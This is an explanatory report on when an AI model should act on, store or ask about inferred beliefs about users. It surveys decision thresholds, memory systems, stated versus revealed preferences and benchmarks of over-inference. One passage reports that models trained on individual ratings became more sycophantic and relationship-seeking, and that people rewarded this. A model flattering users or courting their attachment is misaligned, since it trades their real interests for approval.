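Let p be the probability that a belief about the user is true. The assistant can act on the belief or ignore it. Let L1 be the loss from acting on it if it is false, and L2 the loss from ignoring it if it is true. Acting goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L1. Ignoring goes wrong with probability p, so its expected loss is p × L2. Acting is the better choice when (1 − p) × L1 is smaller than p × L2, which rearranges to

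p > L1/(L1 + L2)

The right-hand side is the evidence threshold. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so the losses can be measured in minutes or by a rough distress score, as long as both use the same unit.

The Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied this reasoning to software in which the user and the program can both take the initiative. His example was LookOut, an add-on for the email program Outlook that estimated from a message's text how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting, and opened the calendar if that probability was above a threshold. Horvitz assigned a utility to each of the four combinations of the program acting or not and the user wanting help or not. L1 is the difference in utility between acting and not acting when the user doesn't want help, and L2 is the same difference when they do. Both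 can change from minute to minute. An unwanted calendar is more disruptive when someone is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold, and a missed chance to help does more harm when they are in a hurry, which lowers it.

The formula gives very different thresholds for different beliefs, as some illustrative losses show. Wrongly concluding that a user likes short replies would annoy her about as much as wrongly ignoring that she does. With losses of 1 and 1, the threshold is 0.5, so the assistant should go with whichever is more likely. For a sensitive trait such as pregnancy, acting on a false belief might upset the user or start a rumour in her family, while ignoring a true one only makes some answers less relevant. With losses of 20 and 1, the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.95. For a possible nut allergy, the loss might be 1 for needlessly leaving nuts out of a recipe and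 99 for wrongly including them, so the assistant should leave them out once the probability of an allergy passes 0.01.

The same losses determine when the assistant may start using nuts again. Acting on the belief that the allergy has gone carries a loss of 99 if the belief is false, and ignoring it carries a loss of 1 if it is true, so the threshold for acting on it is 0.99. With this single table of losses, the assistant needs little evidence to add a hard limit and much more to remove it, without any special rule to protect the limit.

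With a threshold of 0.01, the assistant would also be on the verge of leaving nuts out of recipes for every user it knows nothing about if one person in a hundred had a nut allergy. Most designers would reject that, either because years of needlessly bland recipes should count for more than 1 or because the assistant has better options than leaving nuts out without saying so.

### How much evidence a threshold requires

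The amount of evidence an assistant needs to reach a threshold depends on how probable the belief was to begin with. Under Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a belief by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Going from 5% to 95% means raising the odds from 1 to 19 to 19 to 1, a factor of 361. Suppose a question about soft cheese is three times as likely from a pregnant user as from anyone else. Five independent cues of that strength multiply the odds by 243 and six multiply them by 729, so the assistant needs six to reach 95%.

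Cues about a person are rarely independent. Someone whose sister is pregnant might ask about soft cheese, morning sickness and cots in the same week, so once the assistant has seen one of these questions, the others add less evidence. If every cue after the first multiplied the odds by only 1.5, the assistant would need thirteen cues to reach the threshold. An assistant that counts related cues as independent makes the same mistake as in the golf-photo example and will pass the threshold far too early.

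One sentence from the user can replace all of them. If people write "I'm pregnant" at least 361 times as often when it is true as when it is false, that sentence is enough, unless the user wrote it as part of a short story. The graduated policy therefore comes close to relying on the user's own word when a mistaken belief would do serious harm, and to automatic inference when it would do little.

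The allergy example has the same asymmetry. An assistant that starts with a 0.1% probability of an allergy needs the odds to rise about tenfold to reach 1%, which takes three cues of strength 3. If it later becomes 95% sure, the odds must fall by a factor of 1,881 to return to 1%, which takes seven such cues pointing the other way.

### When a question is worth its cost

Besides acting or doing nothing, LookOut could ask the user. Horvitz showed that this option replaces the single threshold with two, one between doing nothing and asking and one between asking and acting. Suppose a question causes a loss of c whatever the answer, and the answer removes the uncertainty. Asking is better than doing nothing when p × L2 is greater than c, and better than acting when (1 − p) × L1 is greater than c. The assistant should therefore ask when p lies between c/L2 and 1 − c/L1. With c = 0.5, the three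 examples give the following results.

| Belief | L1 | L2 | Act above, if asking is impossible | Ask between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers short replies | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | never |
| Is pregnant | 20 | 1 | 0.952 | 0.5 and 0.975 |
| May have a nut allergy | 1 | 99 | 0.01 | 0.005 and 0.5 |

For reply length, asking is never worthwhile, because the expected loss from guessing is only 0.5 even at p = 0.5. For pregnancy, the assistant should ask over nearly half the range of probabilities, including at p = 0.96, where it would otherwise have acted. For the allergy, it should ask when it has only a vague hint, and leave out the nuts without asking once an allergy is more likely than not.

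These figures assume that the belief affects one decision. A persistent assistant can ask once and use the answer for months. If reply length matters for the next twenty replies, the loss from either mistake becomes 20, and asking is worthwhile when the probability that the belief is true is between 0.025 and 0.975. That somewhat overstates the benefit, since a user who gets long replies she dislikes will probably complain before the twentieth. But it suggests that an assistant with memory should ask more than one without, especially early on.

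Some questions, such as "Are you pregnant?", can do harm because they are intrusive whatever the answer. If asking carries a loss of 1 instead of 0.5, the assistant should never ask, because the better of acting and ignoring never has an expected loss above 0.952. It can still help by giving a response that assumes less. When LookOut could not work out the exact time of a meeting, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. An assistant asked about a medicine that is unsafe in pregnancy can mention the risk, which helps a user who is pregnant and does no harm otherwise.

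Asking also solves a problem that a low threshold creates. An assistant that always leaves out nuts will never see the user enjoy them, and so misses evidence that might correct its belief. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop, called self-reinforcing error. After a few timeouts, an AI agent records that an online service has failed and stops using it, so it never finds out that the service was only limiting traffic temporarily.

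### Two arguments from philosophy

One argument rests on entrenchment, which in belief-change theory is a ranking of beliefs by how reluctant a reasoner should be to give them up. Almeida and Casals describe a reasoner who believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. The reasoner then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. These beliefs can't all be true, but logic alone doesn't determine which to give up, so the reasoner uses the ranking to choose.

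A user model can get into the same position. Say it records that a user is allergic to walnuts, that she ordered a walnut cake, and that she eats what she orders. If the allergy ranks highest, the assistant gives up the assumption that the cake was for her. That is sensible, because wrongly dropping the allergy could harm her. But a false belief is just as hard to remove if it ranks highest, and a ranking only gives the order in which to drop beliefs, not how much evidence it takes to drop one. Almeida and Casals also point out that the theory offers little guidance on where the ranking should come from. It could be based on the losses, with the beliefs that would do the most harm if dropped by mistake at the top.

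Design advice supports the same conclusion for a more everyday reason. Microsoft recommends that AI systems learn from a user's actions over time but limit disruptive changes. L1 and L2 can easily leave out the harm from disruption, since even a correct change may confuse someone used to the old behaviour.

The other argument is about beliefs about people. The philosophers Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder describe a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for eight months and comes home from a reception smelling of wine that somebody spilled on his sleeve. His spouse concludes that he has been drinking. Basu and Schroeder think this belief can wrong him even if she never mentions it. Cases like this support moral encroachment, the thesis that a belief may need more evidence to be justified when holding it falsely would wrong someone. Sarah Moss applies the idea to people who judge an individual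 from statistics about a group. She argues that they may not know what they believe, even if it is true, because they ought to keep in mind that this person could be an exception. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger argues that the risk to the person limits when we may accept a claim because of a generalisation, where accepting a claim means taking it for granted in later reasoning.

Evidentialists object that only evidence can justify a belief. If the smell of wine and the man's history make a relapse 90% likely, his spouse should be 90% confident, however much her suspicion would hurt him. They hold that morality should guide what she says and does, but that people would overlook unwelcome truths if it also guided what they believed. Critics add that many of the standard examples involve poor reasoning from stereotypes, which is already a mistake by ordinary standards of evidence.

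Designers of assistants can largely avoid taking sides. The threshold formula keeps the probability separate from the losses, so an evidentialist can accept it as a rule about conduct. The objection does rule out changing the probability because a mistake would be serious. An assistant that thinks a nut allergy is 3% likely should leave out the nuts, but it shouldn't write "allergic to nuts" in the user model, where the entry might later be copied onto a medical form. It could instead write "possible nut allergy, leave nuts out until confirmed", which records the caution without overstating the evidence.

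### Believing, storing and acting

Believing something to a certain degree, storing it and acting on it are therefore different steps, and the last two need their own thresholds. Storing a guess is risky even if the assistant never uses it, because someone else may see it or the system may later treat it as a fact. If an assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that a user is short of money, it might reasonably include a cheaper hotel in tonight's list but keep no record of her finances.

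Different actions based on the same belief also need different amounts of evidence. A 30% chance that a dinner guest is vegetarian is enough reason to include a meatless dish among ten suggestions, but not to order an entirely vegetarian dinner without checking. Services that estimate users' ages face the same trade-off when they decide whom to treat as a child. A category such as "sensitive" or "dietary" is only a rough guide to the threshold, because the harm from a mistake depends as much on the action as on the belief.

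A threshold restrains an assistant that is deciding whether to drop a hard limit, but it doesn't help if a summary of the conversation leaves the limit out. It also takes p as given, although p should change as the evidence gets older, at a rate that depends on whether the user's life has changed permanently or only for the week.

### What happens when systems grade their evidence

Several recent memory systems give evidence different weights. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes Nous, the system that comes closest to the theory. For each fact about a person, such as their employer, Nous stores a probability for every candidate value and updates them with Bayes' rule. In Singh's test of 385 questions about long conversations, this method roughly tied with the crude rule of keeping the latest value. A language model grading the answers marked 69.6% correct with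 Bayesian updating and 72.5% with the crude rule, while a stricter word-matching measure put Bayesian updating ahead by half a point.

The reason is that Nous had been giving every statement the same reliability, so it tended to settle on the newest or most repeated value anyway, and the conversations contained few real contradictions. Singh then had a model estimate reliability from the wording, with "maybe" lowering it and "confirmed" raising it, and wrote 60 short scenarios with many conflicting statements. When the confident statements were true, Nous found the current value every time, compared with 67% for the crude rule and 90% for a language model that read all the statements. When the confident statements were false, Nous never found the current value, while the crude rule found it 42% of the time.

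Wording is therefore a risky guide, even when users are honest. Hedged statements received an average reliability of 0.23. When there are only two candidate values, a reliability below 0.5 counts as evidence against what the speaker said, so "I think I'm allergic to walnuts" would make the allergy less likely. With a threshold of 0.01, an assistant should not discount a remark like this.

Singh proposes that an assistant should never treat a statement as more reliable than its source, however confidently it is worded. In simulations, fifty false statements from a low-trust channel failed to overturn a belief based on four trusted statements. But this limit also blocks true corrections. When these came through a low-trust channel, accuracy on the conflicting-statement tests fell from 100% to 54%. An assistant that distrusts email would ignore a forged message saying that an allergy had gone,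 but it might also ignore a genuine one from the clinic.

BeliefMem, Liao and colleagues' system, stores rival conclusions, each with its own score. A new conclusion starts between 0.7 and 0.9. Further support of strength s raises a score of p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − s), up to a maximum of 0.99. Two more hints of strength 0.7 would raise a score from 0.7 to 0.97. A single contradiction cuts any score to 0.25, however much evidence supported it. In one test, the correct conclusion ended up with the highest score in 87.7% of cases, so the scores rank conclusions fairly well. But Liao and colleagues say the scores are not calibrated probabilities, so conclusions with a score of 0.9 need not be true nine times in ten. Comparing the scores with a threshold of 0.95 would give a false impression of precision.

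A system can also decide separately whether new evidence should count at all. In *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a gate that does this, called CORE. For each trait, CORE measures whether the latest message is relevant, how ambiguous it is, and how far it conflicts with the current belief. It then commits the evidence to the user model, defers it, or ignores it. If CORE defers the evidence, the belief stays the same, and CORE reassesses it if the user returns to the subject. If CORE commits the evidence, the same measurements help determine how far the belief moves.

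Removing the gate raised the share of unsupported changes from 11.3% to 22.9%. The user model could still change with the gate in place. In a separate test, CORE accepted an explicit, lasting change of preference at once, and a tentative one only after the user had confirmed it. CORE was weaker with new users because it had no settled beliefs about them to compare with a suspicious message. When conversations opened with someone pressing a false preference on it, it accepted the false evidence 20.9% of the time, compared with 11.6% once it had reliable beliefs.

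*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence in words instead of probabilities. One model reads the user's history and the current request, then writes a few short records for a second model that does the task. Each record contains a claim, the evidence for it, its scope, and its status, which can be active, superseded or retracted. For example, an order of oat milk might have the scope "this delivery only", so that it doesn't affect next week's shopping.

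On 5,000 questions about users with changing preferences, HabitusMem scored 53.7% with one answering model and 48.4% with another, almost five points above the next best memory system in each case. Giving the models the user's full history worked better but required them to read about sixty times as much text. A version trained the same way but without the evidence, scope and status labels scored only 1.3 and 1.9 points lower. Most of the advantage came from selecting what the current request needed, since hiding the request from the writing model lowered the scores to about 40% and 34%. On tasks such as ordering deliveries and booking travel, one answering model was more consistent without the labels, succeeding in all four attempts on 17.3% of tasks instead of 13.1%.

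A smaller test shows why good records may not be enough. Lu and colleagues wrote ten cases in which a user asked the assistant to forget a preference. HabitusMem marked the preference as retracted in all ten, but one answering model responded correctly in only one case and the other in only two. One of the models did better with a preference that applied only when the user was with her partner, and always respected that limit. The other respected it in two of ten cases when she was alone.

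### What nobody has tested, and who sets the losses

None of these four systems changes its threshold according to how serious a mistake would be. Lu and colleagues use expected loss to explain their choice of labels but never calculate it. Zhang and colleagues give CORE's gate no information about stakes, so it treats equally clear evidence about an allergy and a favourite band the same way. Nous takes the most probable value as its current belief whether the subject is music or medicine. The graduated policy is soundly derived, and its parts have some support, but these studies don't show that it would leave users better off.

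The policy's most doubtful requirement is that the assistant estimate extreme probabilities accurately. A threshold of 0.01 is useful only if the assistant can distinguish a 1% chance of an allergy from a 0.1% chance. To check that, researchers would need to follow up thousands of unlikely beliefs and count how many turned out to be true. These studies also don't measure how users would feel about the questions the policy generates, and the cost of 0.5 above is only a guess.

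The losses are guesses too, but modest errors in them have a limited effect. Doubling L1 doubles the odds the assistant needs, which is a smaller change than one extra cue of strength 3 makes. Putting a belief in the wrong category is worse. If a user says "I'm vegetarian" for religious reasons and the assistant treats it as a taste in food, the losses could be wrong by a factor of fifty.

Somebody has to estimate how large a loss each kind of mistake would cause, and the obvious candidates all have drawbacks. A company can set sensible defaults, but it may give too much weight to complaints, lawsuits and keeping people engaged, and too little to harms it never hears about. It also can't know that mentioning a pregnancy would be welcome in one household and dangerous in another. The assistant could estimate the losses from the user's behaviour, but those estimates would also be guesses, even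 though their purpose is to make it more careful about guessing.

Users of Horvitz's LookOut could replace its default utilities with their own, or set the thresholds for asking and acting directly. Few people could say whether a mistake about their health is twenty or forty times as bad as an irrelevant answer, but they can say "always check with me before you assume anything medical", which serves the same purpose. It is less clear that users should be free to lower every threshold. A user who prefers the occasional awkward guess to answering questions mostly risks her own embarrassment, but if she tells the assistant to stop asking about nut allergies when she cooks for friends, one of them may be harmed.

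## Do people's words or their actions show better what they want?

Any rule about evidence depends on how much each kind is worth. Economists distinguish stated preferences (what people say they want) from revealed preferences (what their choices imply they want). Supporters of automatic inference rely mainly on choices, while supporters of prior approval rely mainly on words. Researchers have almost two decades of evidence on this disagreement from recommender systems, the programs that pick films, products or posts for people, and some newer evidence from studies of AI assistants.

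### What one viewing is worth

Most services collect far more implicit feedback, such as clicks, views and purchases, than ratings. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), Hu, Koren and Volinsky describe a way to learn from this feedback, which they developed while building a television recommender. They had viewing records but no ratings, and they knew the records could mislead. A viewer may have fallen asleep, or stayed on the channel after the previous programme. Someone may also watch her favourite film once and a series she merely likes every week, so how often she watches something doesn't reliably show how much she likes it.

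They kept two numbers for each person and programme. The first, p, is a guess about preference, which is 1 if the person has watched any of the programme and 0 if not. The second is the confidence in that guess, c = 1 + αr, where r is the number of viewings (0.7 for someone who watched 70% of it) and α is a constant. They got good results with α = 40, which makes the confidence 1 for a programme the person has never watched, 41 after one full viewing and 401 after ten. The system then describes each person by a list of numbers x and each programme by a list y, and chooses these lists to minimise the sum of c(p − x·y)² plus a penalty that keeps the numbers small. An error about a programme someone has watched ten times therefore adds almost ten times as much to the sum as an error of the same size about one she has watched once.

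One viewing gets a weight of 41, but the many programmes that the person has never watched can together outweigh it. Suppose the system had to give a single score to a hundred similar cookery programmes, of which she has watched one, once. Each of the other 99 has a weight of 1. The score with the smallest weighted error is the weighted average of the guesses, 41/(41 + 99), or 0.29. If she had watched that one programme ten times, the score would be 401/(401 + 99), or 0.80. The real system scores each programme separately, but similar programmes affect one another's scores in much the same way. Hu and colleagues also had success with a version in which confidence grows with the logarithm of the count, so the hundredth viewing adds much less than the second.

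The weakest part of viewing data is the zeros, which mark programmes a person has never watched. The person may dislike the programme, may not know it exists, or may have been at work when it was on. Viewing records therefore contain almost no negative evidence, whereas a rating can express dislike. An assistant has the same difficulty when a user has never asked for a pork recipe, because the user may avoid pork for religious reasons or may not have thought of it.

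### How steady people's answers are

People's direct answers also vary when they are asked the same question again. In *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009), 118 people rated the same 100 films in three separate sessions. The typical difference (root mean square) between a person's ratings of the same film in two sessions ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 stars, depending on the comparison.

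This limits how accurate any prediction can be. If each rating is the person's real opinion plus a random error of typical size s, independent between sessions, then the difference between two ratings has a typical size of s√2, so s is between about 0.4 and 0.6 stars. Even a system that predicted everyone's real opinion exactly would typically miss their next rating by that much. Averaging four ratings of the same film would halve the error, but few people will rate a film four times.

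Later studies found similar variation. In *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017), people rated film trailers several times, and only 35% were consistent. About half used two different ratings, and 15% used three or more.

People waver on serious questions too, not just on trailers, where they might be careless because nothing depends on the answer. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a pair 6% to 20% of the time. They were steadiest when seven of the patients' eight characteristics favoured the same patient, and less steady when the characteristics favoured different patients.

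People's judgments of an assistant's replies can also change within days. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of replies to their own past questions and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. They were more consistent when they had first called one reply much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%).

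These figures give a rough idea of how much evidence one comparison provides. If a person has a settled preference and reports it correctly with probability q each time, two reports agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 68% corresponds to q = 0.8. One comparison therefore multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or four, which would raise a belief from 50% to 80%. The factor is about 5.5 for a strong preference and 2.4 for a slight one. These estimates are loose because they come from only ten people, some of whom may really have changed their minds.

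These studies concern matters of degree and close calls, where people have to work out an answer on the spot, so they don't cast doubt on a statement like "I'm allergic to walnuts." People's broad statements about what they want also seem steadier, at least by their own account. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people about 22 months after they had described how they wanted AI to behave, and 92% said their stated preferences still held.

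### When impulse and intention disagree

Random errors tend to cancel out as a system collects more evidence, but the effect of impulse doesn't, because it pushes a person in the same direction every time. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of people whose choices in the moment conflict with what they want. The platform's goal in the model is to make its users happy, but it can observe only how much they use it.

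In a simplified example with made-up numbers, a user opens a video app to read a friend's message, which is worth 6 to her. After each video, she watches another on impulse with probability 0.9, so she watches 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 videos on average. Each video leaves her 0.5 worse off, because the time she loses is worth more to her than the pleasure she gets. The visit is still worth 6 − 5 = 1, so she keeps coming back. The platform then makes the videos a little harder to stop watching, which raises the probability to 0.92. She now watches 12.5 videos on average and the visit is worth 6 − 6.25 = −0.25, so she deletes the app, even though her viewing had only gone up until then.

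In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people can spend long sessions on a platform that do them very little good, and changes to the platform can steadily raise use until people abruptly quit. But if the platform made its videos more worthwhile, users might also watch more and be glad they did. The amount of viewing alone can't show whether users benefited.

More behavioural data can make a system more confident in a false belief. Under Hu and colleagues' formula, 200 viewings of a series would have a weight of 8,001. The system can reasonably be that confident that a user will probably watch the next episode. But the viewings may reflect one recurring impulse rather than how she wants to spend her evenings, and the system can't find out which by counting more of them.

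In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 users of Twitter, which ranked posts by how likely each user was to reply, share or linger (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). For each user, they collected the first ten posts in that ranking and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They then showed the user the posts in random order and asked about each one, including whether the user wanted to see posts like it.

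Overall, people valued the engagement-ranked posts more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they valued the engagement-ranked political posts less, by 0.18. Both effects are small. The ranking had a larger effect on content, favouring posts that expressed anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time there. So people's words and actions roughly agreed on most subjects but diverged on politics, where people react to angry posts they would rather not see.

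Milli and colleagues also reordered each user's roughly twenty posts by the user's stated preferences. The resulting top ten were less angry and less partisan. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing posts by the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Stated preferences can therefore be biased too, though such a small set of posts may have included few civil ones from opponents.

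Three years later, Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) described a way to combine the two. Meta asked randomly chosen viewers of its short videos one question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the matches that Meta had inferred from behaviour using its existing rules. That is far below the 88.5% accuracy that Guo and colleagues found for the interests Meta displays to users, probably because a broad interest in painting is easier to infer than interest in one particular video.

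Meta then trained a model on the survey answers, using its predictions of people's behaviour as some of the inputs, so the model could learn which behaviour went with real interest. Precision rose to 63.2%, and the share of matching videos the system identified rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. In a test with more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and engagement rose by 5.2%. The gain in engagement suggests that a company can sometimes serve both what people say they want and what their behaviour shows. An assistant could do the same on a small scale by asking a few questions to learn what a user's habits mean, then relying on those habits.

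### Tests with AI assistants

The most direct comparison of words and actions is *Should I State or Should I Show?*, by the economists Ellis and Huang (2026). They give the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, which he would have ruled out if he had thought of it. In their experiment, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices, another received that person's instructions, and both had to predict what the person would choose in 13 new pairs.

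The agent with the choices was right 74% of the time and the agent with the instructions 71%, compared with 65% for an agent that knew nothing about the person. Two informative choices were enough to match the written instructions. Two choices between pairs where one lottery was plainly better raised accuracy only to 68%, because most people choose the same way in such cases.

People's own descriptions of their taste fell short mainly because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote the descriptions from a person's choices, accuracy rose to 73%. An assistant could therefore draft a description from the user's behaviour and ask her to approve it, which might satisfy both those who trust words and those who trust actions. The quality of the draft matters, though. When GPT-5.4 both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, it did no better than when it used people's own descriptions.

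The experiment favours choices in one respect, because Ellis and Huang judged both agents by what people later chose. If someone's choices differ from their considered wishes, this test counts the choices as correct. Choices between lotteries are also unusually clear evidence of what someone wants, whereas a purchase may be a gift and a video may be left playing while the user sleeps. The averages also hide differences between people. The choices worked better for 46% of participants and the instructions for 28%, but people could not reliably tell which group they were in. When they had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance.

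Evidence from ordinary conversations gives less support to both words and actions as guides to what people want. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed records from late 2023 in which 1,396 people said in a survey how much they cared about seven qualities in an AI's replies, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 replies. They most clearly rewarded length, which the survey had not mentioned. A reply one standard deviation longer than others to the same question scored 5.56 points higher out of 100.

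On average, the priorities people stated had no detectable link to the text features that the researchers had chosen to represent each quality. But people who cared more about a quality did give higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on it. An assistant that reads "I value informative answers" therefore still has to guess what the user will find informative, and counting facts and figures in a reply was a poor guide.

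Concrete requests were more useful. People who had asked for shorter replies in other conversations favored long replies less, and the link held for earlier conversations alone. For someone who had asked for brevity in all their other conversations, the estimated effect was large enough to cancel the usual advantage of a long reply. Software detected the requests from their wording and missed most of the indirect ones, so these estimates are rough.

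Neither people's words nor their past ratings helped much to predict which of two replies they would prefer. A general model, with no information about the individual, was right for 65.8% of pairs. Adding the person's concrete requests raised this by 0.13 percentage points, the largest gain from any personal information. Stated priorities didn't help, and neither did weights learned from the person's other ratings. Using a better general model raised accuracy by 1.11 points. People did differ consistently in what they rewarded, but most had held only about six conversations. Estimates of a person's preferences from one half of their conversations barely correlated with estimates from the other half (0.02). An assistant with only a few conversations should therefore expect what it learns about a user's taste in replies to be mostly noise, though one with hundreds could do better.

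Kirk and colleagues reached a similar result by having people talk to the models. They trained a separate model on each person's ratings and one model on everyone's ratings combined. In blind conversations, people preferred both kinds to a generic model and to one given a written description of the user. But the individually trained models were only marginally ahead of the shared one. Both kinds had also become more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and people rewarded this. Although a rating is a form of statement, one given on the spot can record an impulse, as a click can. Participants viewed an AI learning about them by asking more favourably than one inferring from their chat history, demographics or psychological profiles.

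Current memory systems also have reason to rely on words because they miss much of the other evidence. *CUE-Mem* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses conversation histories created for 20 invented users. Some facts appear openly, while others appear only as recurring background details, such as a cat meowing behind several voice messages. Given the whole history, with captions for the images and sounds, the model Qwen3.6 correctly answered 76.9% of questions about the open facts and 38.3% of those about the background ones. People who read the same captions scored about 83% on both. When the researchers gave Qwen3.6 a plain written version of the relevant details, it scored 80.8% on the background facts, so its main difficulty was finding the clues rather than drawing conclusions from them.

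### Tastes, goals and limits

For everyday tastes, repeated choices are good evidence, and a concrete request such as "keep it shorter" is better evidence than an abstract one. Mistakes here do little harm, and the next few choices will usually correct them. The assistant still needs evidence that distinguishes one person from another. Ordering pizza on a Friday is weak evidence because so many people do it. Even a correct belief about taste may not be worth using. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared replies written with and without memories from their own ChatGPT accounts. They preferred the reply with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. When the model had instructions to use memories wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

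For long-term goals, the assistant should rely much more on what the user says. Suppose a user says she wants to write a novel, and for three months asks only for help with television quizzes. Her behaviour is strong evidence of how she spends her evenings but weak evidence that she has given up the novel, because people often fail to do what they sincerely want. If the assistant replaced the goal with "enjoys quizzes", it would be putting her impulses ahead of her goal. Statements about goals can also be wishful or out of date, so a long mismatch is a good reason to ask her about the novel, but not to delete the goal from memory.

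Words matter most for learning a user's hard limits, because behaviour gives little evidence of what someone must avoid. An assistant could watch someone eat for a year without learning that nuts would make her ill. But Ellis and Huang's traveller shows that people leave out limits that seem too obvious to mention. If a user turns down three flights with long layovers, the assistant has reason to suspect a limit and ask about it, since it needs little evidence to add a precaution.

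The assistant can treat these beliefs differently only if it knows what each one is based on, which is partly why Lu and colleagues store the evidence with each claim. The designer must also decide whether a person's words or actions should prevail when they conflict, because otherwise the answer depends on the model. Ellis and Huang gave agents both a person's choices and her instructions. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

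## Can models tell what they were told from what they guessed?

An evidence threshold is useful only if the assistant can judge its own evidence. Suppose an assistant is allowed to enter a user's home city on a form only if she has stated it. If the system saved a guess as her statement, the guess will satisfy the rule. The assistant must distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, both when it makes the inference and when it reads its notes months later. It must also adjust its confidence by the right amount as new evidence arrives.

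### What models add to three facts

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measures over-inference, meaning claims about a user that the evidence does not support. Its test, MirageBench, has 150 invented users, each with a profile of 15 attributes, but the model sees only three facts about each. One user mentions working as a software engineer in Seattle, going rock climbing last weekend, and having a cat that knocked over the coffee. The model then writes a dating profile, plans a weekend in an unfamiliar city, writes a recommendation letter, picks a $100 birthday present, describes the user's home, and says what causes the user most stress.

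Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, split the replies into claims about the user and sorted the claims into four classes. The shares below are averages over the 12 models tested.

| Class | Basis for the claim | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Something the user said | Enjoys climbing, from a user who called a climbing trip amazing | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | One common-sense step beyond it | May be a night owl, from a user still watching anime at 4 a.m. | 32.5% |
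| Stereotype | What people of that group or job are supposedly like | Has a modern, functional flat, from a software engineer | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | Nothing | Wants to meet someone who shares a passion for adventure | 31.1% |

About 42% of the 143,616 claims were over-inferences, meaning they were stereotyped or fabricated. The rate ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A person who labelled 400 claims without seeing the judge's answers agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was an over-inference. The best current models are newer than those in the test, but earlier progress was modest. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, over-inferred 45.1% of its claims, and the much stronger GPT-5.5 still over-inferred 38.5%.

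Over-inference varied more by task than by model. It was lowest for the birthday present, at 27%, because a model can start from what the user said and suggest, for example, a chalk bag for a climber. It was highest for the description of the user's home, at 58%, because the user hadn't mentioned any furniture. Recommendation letters had the second-highest rate, at 48%, mostly because such letters are expected to praise specific achievements and the models invented some.

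Some of this guessing is harmless. Someone who asks an assistant to imagine her flat knows it will guess. The scoring is also strict, since "planning a weekend trip" counts as unsupported even when the user has just asked for a weekend itinerary. So the 42% is not the share of an assistant's beliefs that are false, and some of the invented claims may be true.

The models also over-inferred 44.8% of claims about users who fit a stereotype, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, compared with 37.0% of claims about users who defied expectations, such as a male kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts weights. All 12 models showed this gap. They saw only three facts about each user, so the unusual facts seem to have made them guess less.

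### Asking a model to check itself

One safeguard is to have the model review its claims before saving them. Sun and colleagues tested this by asking each model to sort the claims in its own replies into the same four classes. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its claims as over-inference, while the judge classed 49% that way. Kimi-K2.5 overestimated its over-inference, at 58% compared with the judge's 43%.

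Across the 12 models, those that reported the least over-inference tended to show the most (rank correlation −0.60, 95% interval −0.90 to +0.06). This result is uncertain because the sample is small and several of the models come from the same companies. But even if the true correlation were zero, a designer could not find the most careful model by comparing self-reports. The likely explanation is that models differ in how strictly they judge their own guesses, and a lenient model rates nearly all of its guesses as reasonable.

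Self-review is more useful for comparing replies from the same model. When one reply had more over-inference than the model's typical reply and another had less, the model's own review gave the first a higher over-inference score 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. For nine of the 12 models, the figure was at least 74%. That is good enough to pick out replies for a second look. But a memory system has to decide about individual claims, and this comparison doesn't show how well models do that, because the model and the judge often divided a reply into different claims.

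Models did much better when drawing inferences was the whole task. When they were asked to list what they could infer from the three facts and mark each item as stated or inferred, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of items incorrect. So models can separate evidence from guesswork fairly well when asked to, but often don't while writing something else. A designer might have the assistant list its supported beliefs in a separate step and save only those. Sun and colleagues did not test this or any other remedy.

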